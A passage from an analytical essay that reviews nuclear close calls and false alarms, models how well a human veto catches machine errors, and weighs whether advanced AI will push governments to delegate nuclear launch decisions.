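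Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw the exchange on the tower, and the National Security Archive has called Orlov's description of the torpedo order "controversial". Arkhipov was there, but he spoke about it publicly only once, in 1997, and was angry that the story had come out. He described aircraft 20 to 30 metres above the tower and more than 300 cannon shells, and said a captain in that position could have dived and treated the encounter as war. He said nothing about his own part and mentioned nuclear weapons only in referring to a newspaper headline. The submarine commanders' draft report of December 1962 also leaves the incident out.

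In these accounts, Arkhipov talks a frightened captain out of a mistake, which is a smaller claim than the popular one that he vetoed a launch. Lewis and colleagues write that firing the torpedo from B-59 required three senior officers to agree, so he may have held a formal veto, but he doesn't use it in any of these versions. In Ketov's version, a blocked stairway also helped.

If Savitsky had fired the torpedo, President Kennedy would have had to decide how to answer a nuclear attack on his ships while his forces were preparing to invade Cuba. An automatic system might have done worse than Savitsky. According to Lewis and colleagues, the captains' orders allowed them to use the torpedo if they came under fire on the surface. A machine following that rule would have had to distinguish shells fired past the boat from shells fired at it, and Arkhipov said the difference took a couple of minutes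 to become clear.

### The disputed order on Okinawa

A story from the next day would be the clearest refusal on record if true. John Bordne, a former American airman, told it in a 2015 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He said that crews of nuclear cruise missiles on Okinawa, then under American rule, received an apparently valid order to launch. The senior officer on the shift, Captain William Bassett, was suspicious because American forces were not on their highest alert and some of the targets were outside the Soviet Union. He made the crews wait while he asked for confirmation, and a new order then told them to stand down.

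Bassett had died before the article appeared. Other veterans of the missile units told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that the incident had not happened, and no declassified document is known to confirm it, so it is weak evidence so far. Even in Bordne's account, Bassett doubted that the order was sound and asked about it, much as Major Hering later did in the classroom.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

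The American cases are much better documented because officials wrote about them within days. On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning displays of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. Press reports said someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the simulation was part of a software test, and NORAD could not reproduce the way it got onto the live displays.

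Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a memo, which Odom forwarded at the White House (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed signs that the attack was not real. The NORAD display showed more than 200 incoming submarine missiles, but the radars, which were working normally, had detected none. The duty officers held a Threat Assessment Conference, one level below the conference that would have brought in the president, and judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

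The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "Attack Was Underway", which contradicts both accounts. By the time the alarm ended, ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

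Sources also disagree about how far the nuclear forces reacted. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown had reason to be reassuring, but he was writing within two weeks of the event. He praised everyone involved for good judgement, whereas Senator Charles Percy, who was at NORAD that day, remembered that "panic broke out".

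The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a failing computer chip worth 46 cents. NORAD's computers constantly sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, to check that the lines worked. The chip put 2s in place of some of the zeros. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, who runs a website on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the night from declassified documents:

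- **02:25** The display at Strategic Air Command shows 2 submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later 200.
- **02:27** The duty controller there sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- **02:28** NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything.
- **02:39** Pentagon officers, whose display now also shows 200 missiles, call a conference.
- **02:40** NORAD assesses the warning as false.
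- **02:49** The Pentagon duty officer raises the conference to a Threat Assessment Conference, although a Senate report found that every command post already thought the data were wrong.
- **02:51** An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific.
- **02:57** The conference ends, 29 minutes after NORAD's first all-clear.

At one point a display showed that 220 missiles had landed. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false warning appeared again. William Odom, a White House military aide, reported that day in *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) that some bomber crews had scrambled and started their engines.

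Podvig criticizes the officers for continuing to act on a display of random numbers, as their checklists required, even though satellites and radars showed no attack. He concludes that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything". But neither alarm came close to a launch, since nobody called the top-level conference that would have brought in the president.

If no people had been involved, the outcome would have depended on which data the machine used. A launch computer connected to NORAD's missile count would have registered an attack on all three days, while one connected to the satellites and radars would have registered none. The safeguard that worked was a second source of information, and a program can compare two sources as well as an officer can. But it will do so only if its designers expected the sources to disagree, and NORAD's designers had not expected a line-test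 message to report an attack.

The most alarming story from these years, and one of the least reliable, comes from a memoir by the former CIA director Robert Gates. He writes that Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, one night to say that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, but he waited for confirmation. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

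Gates dates the call Brzezinski described to November 1979, while both Kimball and Lewis et al. date it to June 1980. Odom's notes, published in 2020, cast doubt on whether it happened as Brzezinski described, and Brzezinski may have combined two alarms. Odom did receive such a call himself. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the Pentagon woke him on 3 October 1979 to report a missile launched off Oregon, and he later wondered how he should have used the remaining four or five minutes.

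### Petrov's report

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow when its computer indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. His task was to report warnings to his superiors, and he could not launch anything himself. He told them it was a false alarm, and 15 to 20 minutes later it was clear that he was right. He later explained that sunlight reflected from the Earth could mislead the satellite.

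Petrov doubted the warning because five missiles were far too few for a first strike, and because the system could not confirm the missiles' exhaust trails. He also knew the software unusually well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his time fine-tuning it, and the Soviet Union had put it into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. A different officer might have had less reason to distrust it.

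Experts disagree about what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a critic of nuclear alert, thought that Soviet leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig thinks they would not. The computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command, where at least three levels would have assessed it. Even if all of them had believed it, they would at most have issued a preliminary command to prepare the forces. The Soviets planned to launch only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, a condition Perimeter's designers also used.

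Podvig still admires Petrov, who contradicted the system without knowing what the others would do. The system's designers were proud that a computer made the assessment. The story comes mostly from interviews Petrov gave many years later, though Podvig sees no reason to doubt him. A semi-official Russian account mentions what seems to be the same alarm but dates it to July.

### Able Archer and the Norwegian rocket

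When Petrov's alarm sounded, Soviet leaders were already worried about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise planned for that autumn, according to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001). During the exercise that November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe went on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised his commander not to raise the American alert in response.

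Perroots was deciding whether to raise the alert level, not whether to launch. But Soviet intelligence feared that an exercise might hide a real attack, and a higher American alert would have looked like further evidence of one. A presidential advisory board reviewed the episode in 1990 and, in a report released in 2015, treated his decision as fortunate but poorly informed.

It is uncertain how much danger Perroots averted. Lewis and colleagues quote British defence staff who thought the Soviet reaction was unprecedented, but also a Soviet general, Andrian Danilevich, who said that nobody on the General Staff had believed a strike was imminent. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2021) argues that there is no proof that the Soviet aircraft had live nuclear weapons ready for use. It also cites a 1984 American intelligence estimate, according to which a government expecting war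 would have alerted more than a few air units. If the sceptics are right, Perroots prevented a needless scare but probably not a war.

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar detected a rocket from Norway that resembled an American submarine missile. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. A month earlier, Norway had sent Russia the launch site, the expected landing zone and a range of dates, but the radar operators apparently never received them. Within minutes President Boris Yeltsin had one of the three briefcases used to authorise a nuclear launch. He spoke by phone with the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Kolesnikov, while they followed the rocket's path. After several minutes they could see that it would land outside Russia.

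The warning system had correctly detected a rocket. A single missile might have been the start of a larger attack, meant to disable Russia's radars with an electromagnetic pulse. Yeltsin and Kolesnikov used the procedure as its designers intended and waited until the data showed whether it was an attack. An automatic system could have waited too, but only if somebody had decided beforehand how long it should wait after detecting a single unexplained missile.

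### How few of them refused

The table sorts the cases by what the person did and shows what else would have had to happen before anyone used a nuclear weapon.

| Case | What the person did | What would still have had to happen | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | Restrained a commander | The order had to reach the torpedo officer | 1995, in the Russian press |
| Okinawa, 1962 (disputed) | Held back an order and queried it | The crews had to obey | 2015 |
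| NORAD, 1979 and 1980 | Recognised false alarms under normal procedure | The president had to join a conference and order a launch | Within days |
| Petrov, 1983 | Recognised a false alarm against the computer's assessment | Several levels of command had to believe it, and the leaders had to order a launch | Years later |
| Perroots, 1983 | Advised against a higher alert | Both sides had to escalate | Official review released in 2015 |
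| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Waited for more data | Yeltsin had to order a launch | The same day |

Only the Okinawa story involves holding back a launch order, and the evidence for it is the weakest. Petrov departed less from what was expected of him, since he made the report his job required but contradicted the computer in it.

A less famous case is a clearer example of someone skipping an expected step. Lewis and colleagues describe how Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for Britain and the United States, had a telephone code to warn of an imminent Soviet attack. In November 1962, after his arrest, somebody used it. Gervase Cowell, the British intelligence chief in Moscow, judged that the Soviets had broken the code and did not tell London, though he should have. Penkovsky's CIA handler received the same signal and reported it. His superiors made further checks, which led to the Soviets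 catching and expelling an American diplomat. Neither man's decision led towards war.

### Luck or safeguards

Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individuals saved it several times, "often in disobedience of protocol". Their cases support the claim about luck better than the claim about disobedience. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), also doubts that the safeguards were as good as officials claimed, but he puts more blame on organisations. The National Security Archive summarises his argument that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from flaws in the design of the warning system. Officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape, which let them keep believing that the system was foolproof.

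Sagan also argues, plausibly, that the same alarms might have gone worse at another time, for example during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that low tension helped make officers sceptical in 1979. Soviet tests could also set off an alert by themselves. A memo published by the National Security Archive describes one such alert on 14 March of a year in Carter's presidency, when the possible path of a real Soviet missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers ended the resulting conference after five minutes, once they knew that both test missiles had landed in Kamchatka.

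The French strategist Bruno Tertrais disagrees that luck explains the outcome. In *"On the brink"—really?* (2017), he examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had, with rare exceptions, been careful, and that none of the incidents came very close to disaster. The historian Francis Gavin, who is similarly sceptical, suggests in *How Dangerous?* (2020) that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis.

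The two camps agree on most of what happened but disagree about whether the remaining safeguards would have held if the person involved had acted differently. The absence of a nuclear war can't settle that. If each of Tertrais's 12 technical incidents had carried a 5% chance of nuclear use, the world would still have come through all 12 without it about 54% of the time. A record without nuclear use is therefore expected if the safeguards were good, but unsurprising even if they were poor.

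The sample also includes only cases that ended well, because a nuclear war might have left few records and few people to study them. The political scientist Andrew Bennett notes that secrecy makes any list of close calls biased and incomplete, so the known cases give only a lower bound on the danger. Lewis and colleagues found no reported incident in China, and warn that secrecy may explain why.

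But secrecy and habit also hide the routine cases. Around 1980, American command centres held between 1,500 and 2,000 of the lowest-level missile conferences a year. Before June 1980, NORAD did not record the two or three false signals a year caused by equipment faults. Memory is unreliable too, since a witness speaking thirty years later can exaggerate a story, or play it down to protect his service, as Arkhipov did. Intentions are also hard to judge. Another captain in the Cuban crisis, Nikolai Shumkov of B-130, ordered his torpedoes readied mainly because he feared that the political officer would report him for reluctance.

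Neither reading is a good argument for replacing the person. If Tertrais is right, careful people inside layered systems have kept the peace, and a fully automatic launch system would remove people from every layer. If Podvig is right about Soviet procedure, a computer could have done Petrov's job without causing a war, because other people would still have checked its warning. That safeguard would be lost if computers replaced those people too.

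If Lewis and colleagues are right, the human check is less reliable than the famous stories suggest, because the next officer might believe the computer. They recommend giving leaders more time and involving more people in decisions. Odom made a related argument in 1979, when he opposed firing missiles rapidly in response to electronic warnings. He thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" (National Security Archive, 2019). This objection applies whether a president or a program gives the order, but a president can decide to wait for better information.

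### What a rival could learn from these cases

Most of these cases can't have weakened anyone's threats at the time, because rivals didn't know about them. The submarine commanders tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost 40 years, and Petrov's alarm was secret too.

The American alarms became public within days, and the government used them to advertise its human safeguards. In June 1980 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, asked Secretary of State Edmund Muskie about the alarms. According to the National Security Archive, Muskie played them down and pointed to "human judgment" as what would keep such errors from leading to war. The government would have been unlikely to tell its main rival this if it had worried that a human veto made it look weak.

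The Soviet leaders do not seem to have concluded that the Americans would never launch. After the 1979 false alarm, Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried about press reports that the top American leaders had not been told. An American defence official, asked in 1980 whether an alert might set off a chain reaction, hoped that the Soviets had "the safeguards we do". Each side wanted the other to have people who would catch a false alarm. This fits the argument that a human veto helps assure a rival that it will not be punished by mistake.

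A rival today can read about all these cases and would learn that people tend to hold back when they doubt that an attack is real. The argument for removing the veto concerns a leader who knows the attack is real and sees no point in retaliating. None of these people was in that position, so their restraint is weak evidence of what such a leader would do.

The closest evidence on whether people would veto a response comes from the few who briefly believed that an attack had begun. In both Orlov's and Ketov's versions, Savitsky's first impulse was to use the nuclear torpedo. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. Both stories are second-hand, and one may not have happened as told. But they give a rival some reason to doubt that a person who believed an attack was real would veto the response.

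## How often automatic systems err, and whether a human check catches it

The well-known false alarms all ended without a launch, so they can't show how often a person would fail to catch one. The accident argument depends on that rate and on how often serious alarms occur. Suppose that alarms bad enough to trigger an automatic launch occur f times a year, and that a person with a veto stops a share r of them. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is then about

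f × (1 − r).

Suppose there is one such alarm every ten years (f = 0.1) and the person stops nine in ten (r = 0.9). The risk is about 1% a year, or 33% over 40 years. Without the person, it is 10% a year, or more than 98% over 40 years. The veto reduces the annual risk by f × r, or nine percentage points.

Some false alarms are much harder to catch than others. Suppose nine in ten are crude faults that an officer catches 99% of the time, and the tenth looks so much like a real attack that he catches it only 10% of the time. Overall he catches about 90%. If engineers then eliminate the crude faults, false alarms drop to one in a hundred years, but his catch rate r drops to 10%, so the veto reduces the yearly risk by only 0.1 percentage points. An officer's success with crude faults is therefore poor evidence of how he would handle a convincing false alarm.

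### Counting alarms

American records from 1977 to 1983 give some idea of how often warning systems err. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses counts of the conferences that officers held when a sensor gave a first sign of attack. They held 999 in those seven years, between 43 and 255 a year. The 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year around 1980 apparently included routine ones where nobody suspected an attack. Over the same seven years, officers held six Threat Assessment Conferences, and there is no known case of the higher-level conference that brings in the president.

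A machine that launched at the first sign of attack would have fired within days. One that launched on the evidence behind a Threat Assessment Conference would have fired six times in seven years, and one that launched only at the highest level would not have fired at all. So f depends largely on the threshold the designers choose.

People stopped all six of the serious alarms. But a check that catches 61% of such alarms would catch six in a row about one time in twenty, so we can't conclude from this record that the catch rate, r, is high.

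Barrett and colleagues put these counts into a model in which an alarm has to pass each level before leaders decide whether to launch. They counted only one case of that last decision, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when Yeltsin held back. From that case, the model puts the average chance that leaders would launch on a false alarm in calm times at one in three. For a crisis, with no cases, it puts the chance at one in two.

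The estimated risk of a mistaken American or Russian launch averages 2% a year, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%. Over 40 years at a constant rate, an annual risk of 0.02% to 7% would mean a total risk of under 1% to about 95%. Barrett and colleagues think the lower values are more plausible, because four decades had passed without such a war. They also warn that their model leaves out many ways the systems could fail.

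In Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* (2023), Oliver Guest estimated that AI built for particular tasks would make nuclear war about 30% more likely over 30 years. He attributed roughly a third of that increase to giving machines a part in launch decisions. He did no formal modelling and called the numbers subjective.

### How long a check takes

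The model also shows why r depends on time. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time operators need to recognise a false alarm follows an exponential distribution, with a most likely mean of 3.5 minutes. The chance that a false alarm is still unresolved after w minutes is then e^(−w/3.5). The decision times in the table come from the best guesses in their *Appendix and Supplement*, for a state willing to launch on a warning from one kind of sensor.

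| Apparent attack | Time leaders have to decide | Chance the false alarm is still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles at the United States | 20 minutes | 0.3% |
| Land-based missiles at Russia | 16 minutes | 1% |
| Submarine missiles at the United States | 3 minutes | 40% |
| Submarine missiles at Russia | almost none | almost 100% |

The veto is nearly useless in the last row, no matter how careful the person is. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the model's median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year.

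A crisis weakens the check further. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two justified high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis the intelligence may already point to an attack, so one faulty sensor could supply the second sign.

### The Patriot crew's minute

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's descent matched the computer's very broad criteria for such missiles, and the aircraft's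 identification signal had failed. The battery's crew then fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But a crew that believes a missile is coming straight at it has a strong reason not to wait, and the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". It taught them to recognise generic threats more than to identify false alarms. The crew also knew little beyond what was on their own screen. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

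On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot (The Register, 2004). The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements in the war. That matches two friendly aircraft out of eleven engagements, the other nine being the Iraqi ballistic missiles counted by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel advising the Pentagon. The Board noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, so even a very low error rate could lead to a friendly aircraft being shot down. It thought the largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but recommended giving operators more control.

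The public reports don't give the number of friendly aircraft the crews recognised in time, so we can't calculate r from these two failures. But both failures show that a human check can fail even when the person has some time to use it.

### Who defers to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is in effect fully automatic. The paper also shows that extra time is not always enough to prevent the bias. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 of its branch managers for embezzlement because officials, who did not have to decide quickly, believed a faulty accounting system over substantial evidence against it.

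Lauren Kahn argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that having a human in the loop creates "a false sense of security", because a person's presence does not by itself prevent over-reliance on the machine. If she is right, a person who must approve each launch may in practice only endorse the machine's output. She adds that human control can increase the risk. Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

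In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested how deference varies with knowledge of AI. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge a partly or wholly obscured aircraft. They then usually received a recommendation, right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

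With other characteristics held at their averages, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching after the AI's advice. The chance peaked at 25% for people with some background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as distrust among beginners, overconfidence among people who know a little, and more balanced judgement among people who know a lot. The 16% estimate is the least certain because few participants were near the top of the scale.

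Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias because it includes people who correctly changed a wrong answer. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so following advice was often sensible. They gave an initial answer before seeing the recommendation, while the Patriot crew saw the computer's classification first. People who see the machine's answer first may defer to it more.

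### Overrides that people could not use in time

The stock market's flash crash of 2010 probably happened too fast for people to stop it. According to the regulators' investigation, one fund's program sold futures contracts at a pace tied to trading volume, whatever the price. Futures stopped falling after the exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. People later corrected some of the damage by cancelling thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

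Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could override its stabilizing software, but they did not understand the system well enough to do so in time. Boeing had added the software to keep the aircraft stable and prevent a stall. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and the crew narrowly avoided a crash in a third incident. Kahn and colleagues write that Boeing had not explained the change well. American accident investigators found that pilots on all three flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed when it assessed the danger. An estimate of r based on Boeing's assumptions about pilots would have been too high.

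### The mistakes people add

People also fire when the machine's information indicates that they shouldn't. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis air-defence system can operate almost as automatically as Patriot, but the Navy trained its crews to make the decisions themselves and not to rely on it too readily. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The crew was fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, the year before.

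This is evidence against giving people sole control, but not against giving them a veto. The crew could start an attack as well as stop one. If a launch had required both their approval and a hostile classification by Aegis, the airliner would probably have survived. The same rule would not have saved the Tornado, because in that case the computer and the crew made the same mistake.

A person with only a veto may still block a justified response, because people sometimes fail to act on a correct warning. In 2009 the crew of Air France Flight 447 put their aircraft into a stall after ice disrupted its speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The computer warned them, but amid a confusing series of alerts they did not recognise the stall, and the aircraft crashed.

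That kind of mistake need not weaken deterrence much. Suppose a machine misses 5% of real attacks and a person wrongly stops 10% of the responses it proposes. An attacker still faces an 85.5% chance of punishment, far above the 17% that was enough to deter the rival in the earlier example.

### What a weak veto costs

A rival may know that a person can stop the machine but not how well that person would catch a false alarm. Suppose two states each face one serious false alarm in ten years. One gives its officers time, independent sources of information and practice with false alarms, and they stop nine in ten. The other gives its officers a minute and a single screen, and they stop one in ten. The first state's veto lowers the yearly risk of acting on a false alarm by nine percentage points, and the second's lowers it by only one. If rivals expect the same restraint from both, the second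 state loses as much credibility as the first but gains only about a ninth of the safety.

If rivals learned that the second state's officers approve almost anything the machine proposes, as they might, they would have less reason to count on a veto but more reason to fear a launch by mistake. The state could remove the veto and accept one more percentage point of yearly risk, or it could give its officers more time and better information and training. If better checking raised r to 0.9, the yearly risk would fall from 9% to 1%. Rivals would have no new reason to expect restraint after a real attack, provided the officers judged only whether the warning was true.

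## Does advanced AI increase the pressure to delegate escalation?

A government delegates escalation when it lets software decide whether to raise the level of violence, up to a nuclear launch. Better software could give officers more time and information to check an alarm, but it could also tempt their government to do without the check. Horowitz, who co-ran the British surveys and worked on new military capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, sets out the arguments on both sides in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He writes that nobody yet has the evidence to settle the question, because armed forces have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems.

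Speed and credibility are still separate pressures. More warning time helps a leader who fears deciding too late, but it doesn't make his threats more credible to rivals who expect him to hold back.

### War too fast for approval

Armed forces want AI partly to fight at what Robert Work, a former American deputy defense secretary, called "machine speed". If a unit needs ten minutes to get human approval for each move, and its opponent's software moves every ten seconds, the opponent could make sixty more moves before the unit answers the first. That delay is a strong reason to drop approval for single shots in a conventional battle, but it is not yet a reason to drop it for a nuclear launch.

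Horowitz describes how the pressure could spread from conventional war to nuclear weapons. Leaders may fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, or dying in a strike before they can decide. They might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, or predelegation, which means giving subordinates advance authority to launch. Haste also pushes people towards intuitive judgements. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that today's systems could speed up a spiral of escalation and overwhelm leaders with information.

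Launch on warning gives people less time, and predelegation gives more people the authority to launch, but a person still decides in both cases. Speed is an argument for automatic launch only if even a local commander would be too slow.

Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt the chain. Governments already expect to consider nuclear weapons when a conventional war is going badly and time is short, so a faster defeat need not change their plans. He makes an exception for countries whose conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, since an attack on one could disable the other.

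AI might even give officers more time by recognising a launch sooner. In the model described earlier, officers fail to resolve about 40% of false alarms when they have three minutes to decide, and about 24% when they have five. The speed argument would be weaker if nuclear powers fought very fast conventional wars without shortening their launch procedures, and stronger if they moved to launch on warning and gave the pace of AI-enabled war as the reason.

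### Submarines and mobile missiles that can no longer hide

A country that is sure it can retaliate has little need to act quickly. Gottemoeller (2021), a former American arms negotiator, points out that this confidence has let Britain and France keep far fewer weapons than Russia. She argues that sensors everywhere, combined with software that can analyse their data, are making retaliatory forces detectable, perhaps including missiles on trucks and submarines at sea. Drones could follow the trucks, and sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines on their way out.

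Suppose a country always has two submarines at sea and an attacker has a 2% chance of finding and sinking each one. The attacker would have a 0.04% chance of destroying both. If better sensors raised the chance for each submarine to 30%, the chance of destroying both would be 9%, or higher if finding one helped the attacker find the other. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025 that the most important question about AI's effect on global security may be whether it undermines deterrence in this way. They warned that countries could adopt riskier postures and have dangerously little time to respond.

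This danger calls for a different machine from Perimeter. The Soviet system waited for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, which helps if the leaders are dead but their missiles have survived. A country that expects to lose its missiles has to fire them before the explosions, so its machine would have to act on warning alone, when false alarms are hardest to rule out.

Horowitz doubts that the hunt would succeed. The attacker has to find a launcher and hit it before it moves. If a truck drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the strike takes 20 minutes to arrive, the truck could be anywhere within about 13 kilometres, an area of more than 500 square kilometres. The attacker would have to do this for every launcher at once, because any that survived could be used to retaliate. At sea, underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly, and a navy would need an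 enormous number of sensors even to watch the narrow passages.

A navy that followed another country's submarines continuously for months would prove him wrong on this point. But the fear can do harm even if the technology fails, because a government might delegate in the mistaken belief that its submarines were exposed.

### Machines that seem reliable enough

In the bargaining game described earlier, removing the veto is worthwhile if the concession it wins outweighs the expected loss from the accidents it causes. AI could make removal more attractive by making accidents seem unlikely. Suppose that a concession is worth 5 and an accidental war is a loss of 1,000 on the same scale. Delegation is then worthwhile if the chance of an accidental war is below 0.5% per crisis. A government that put the chance at 0.2% would delegate, but if the true figure was 1%, it would be accepting an expected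 loss of 10 to gain 5.

To be 95% confident that the misfire rate was below 0.5%, engineers would have to run the machine through about 600 realistic crises without a misfire. They can simulate 600 crises, but no warning system has recorded a nuclear attack, so they have no real attack data to base the simulations on.

Horowitz expects trust in a new military technology to pass through three stages. At first people trust it too much, and automation bias does the most damage. After some failures they trust it too little, as Union generals did in the American Civil War when they preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better ones that loaded from the rear. With experience, trust comes to match performance. The survey he ran with Lauren Kahn only partly fits this pattern. The people who knew least about AI were wary of it, those who knew a little were the most inclined to defer to it, and those who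 knew more were less inclined to do so.

On this view the greatest danger comes when software is good enough to excite armed forces but still has serious faults. If progress were very slow, the software would not be good enough to deploy, and very fast progress might remove the faults before they did much harm. Horowitz also thinks a little too much distrust may be healthy in an officer who watches for missiles.

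Experience may not help much with nuclear warning, because officers get none with real attacks. It also doesn't remove the bargaining motive. A reliable machine causes fewer accidents, which makes removing the human veto less risky. Horowitz is concerned with misplaced trust, but well-placed trust could also tempt a government that wanted a more credible threat to remove the veto. His account of the three stages would be wrong if experienced operators kept accepting a machine's errors as often as people with only a little experience do.

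### Rivals who may have delegated already

Outsiders can't see how much a system does by itself, so governments also have to guess how much their rivals have delegated. A rumour that a rival has delegated strengthens the speed argument for delegating, because the rival's system might respond within seconds, but it weakens the credibility argument.

In bargaining, a rumour that a rival has removed its human veto is a reason for a state to keep its own. In the version of the game where two irrevocable threats could collide, a state gained by removing its veto only if it thought the chance that its rival had already done so was below 75%. A state that is sure its rival's machine can't be stopped does better to keep its veto and give way. So if governments rushed to automate after learning that a rival had, that would suggest fear of being slow more than a search for bargaining power.

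### Which leaders would give up control

Horowitz mainly argues that a state's willingness to take risks with AI depends on its confidence in its second-strike forces. A state that is sure it can retaliate gains little from a faster but less reliable system. He expects vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, to be most tempted by such a system.

In his view, most leaders also want to control any escalation themselves, and armed forces want weapons that work, which is why they test them at length. When the United States was developing its B-21 bomber, General Robin Rand, who ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, wanted a crew on board. "I like the man in the loop", he said. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that the decision to use nuclear weapons is the one leaders are least likely to hand to a computer, though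 it concedes that Perimeter is a counterexample.

Russia is the exception in Horowitz's account too. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin described a nuclear-armed underwater drone, later named Poseidon, that could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. Experts disagree about whether it exists. Horowitz thinks such projects make sense for a country that sees itself as weaker in conventional forces and so relies more on nuclear weapons.

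Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, and Chris McGuire, who was the State Department's lead expert on nuclear arms control with Russia, draw a similar distinction between the countries. According to the summary of their March 2026 podcast, ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, they think the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command but Russia does. One possible reason, based on Horowitz's argument, is that American leaders can count on enough of their forces surviving an attack.

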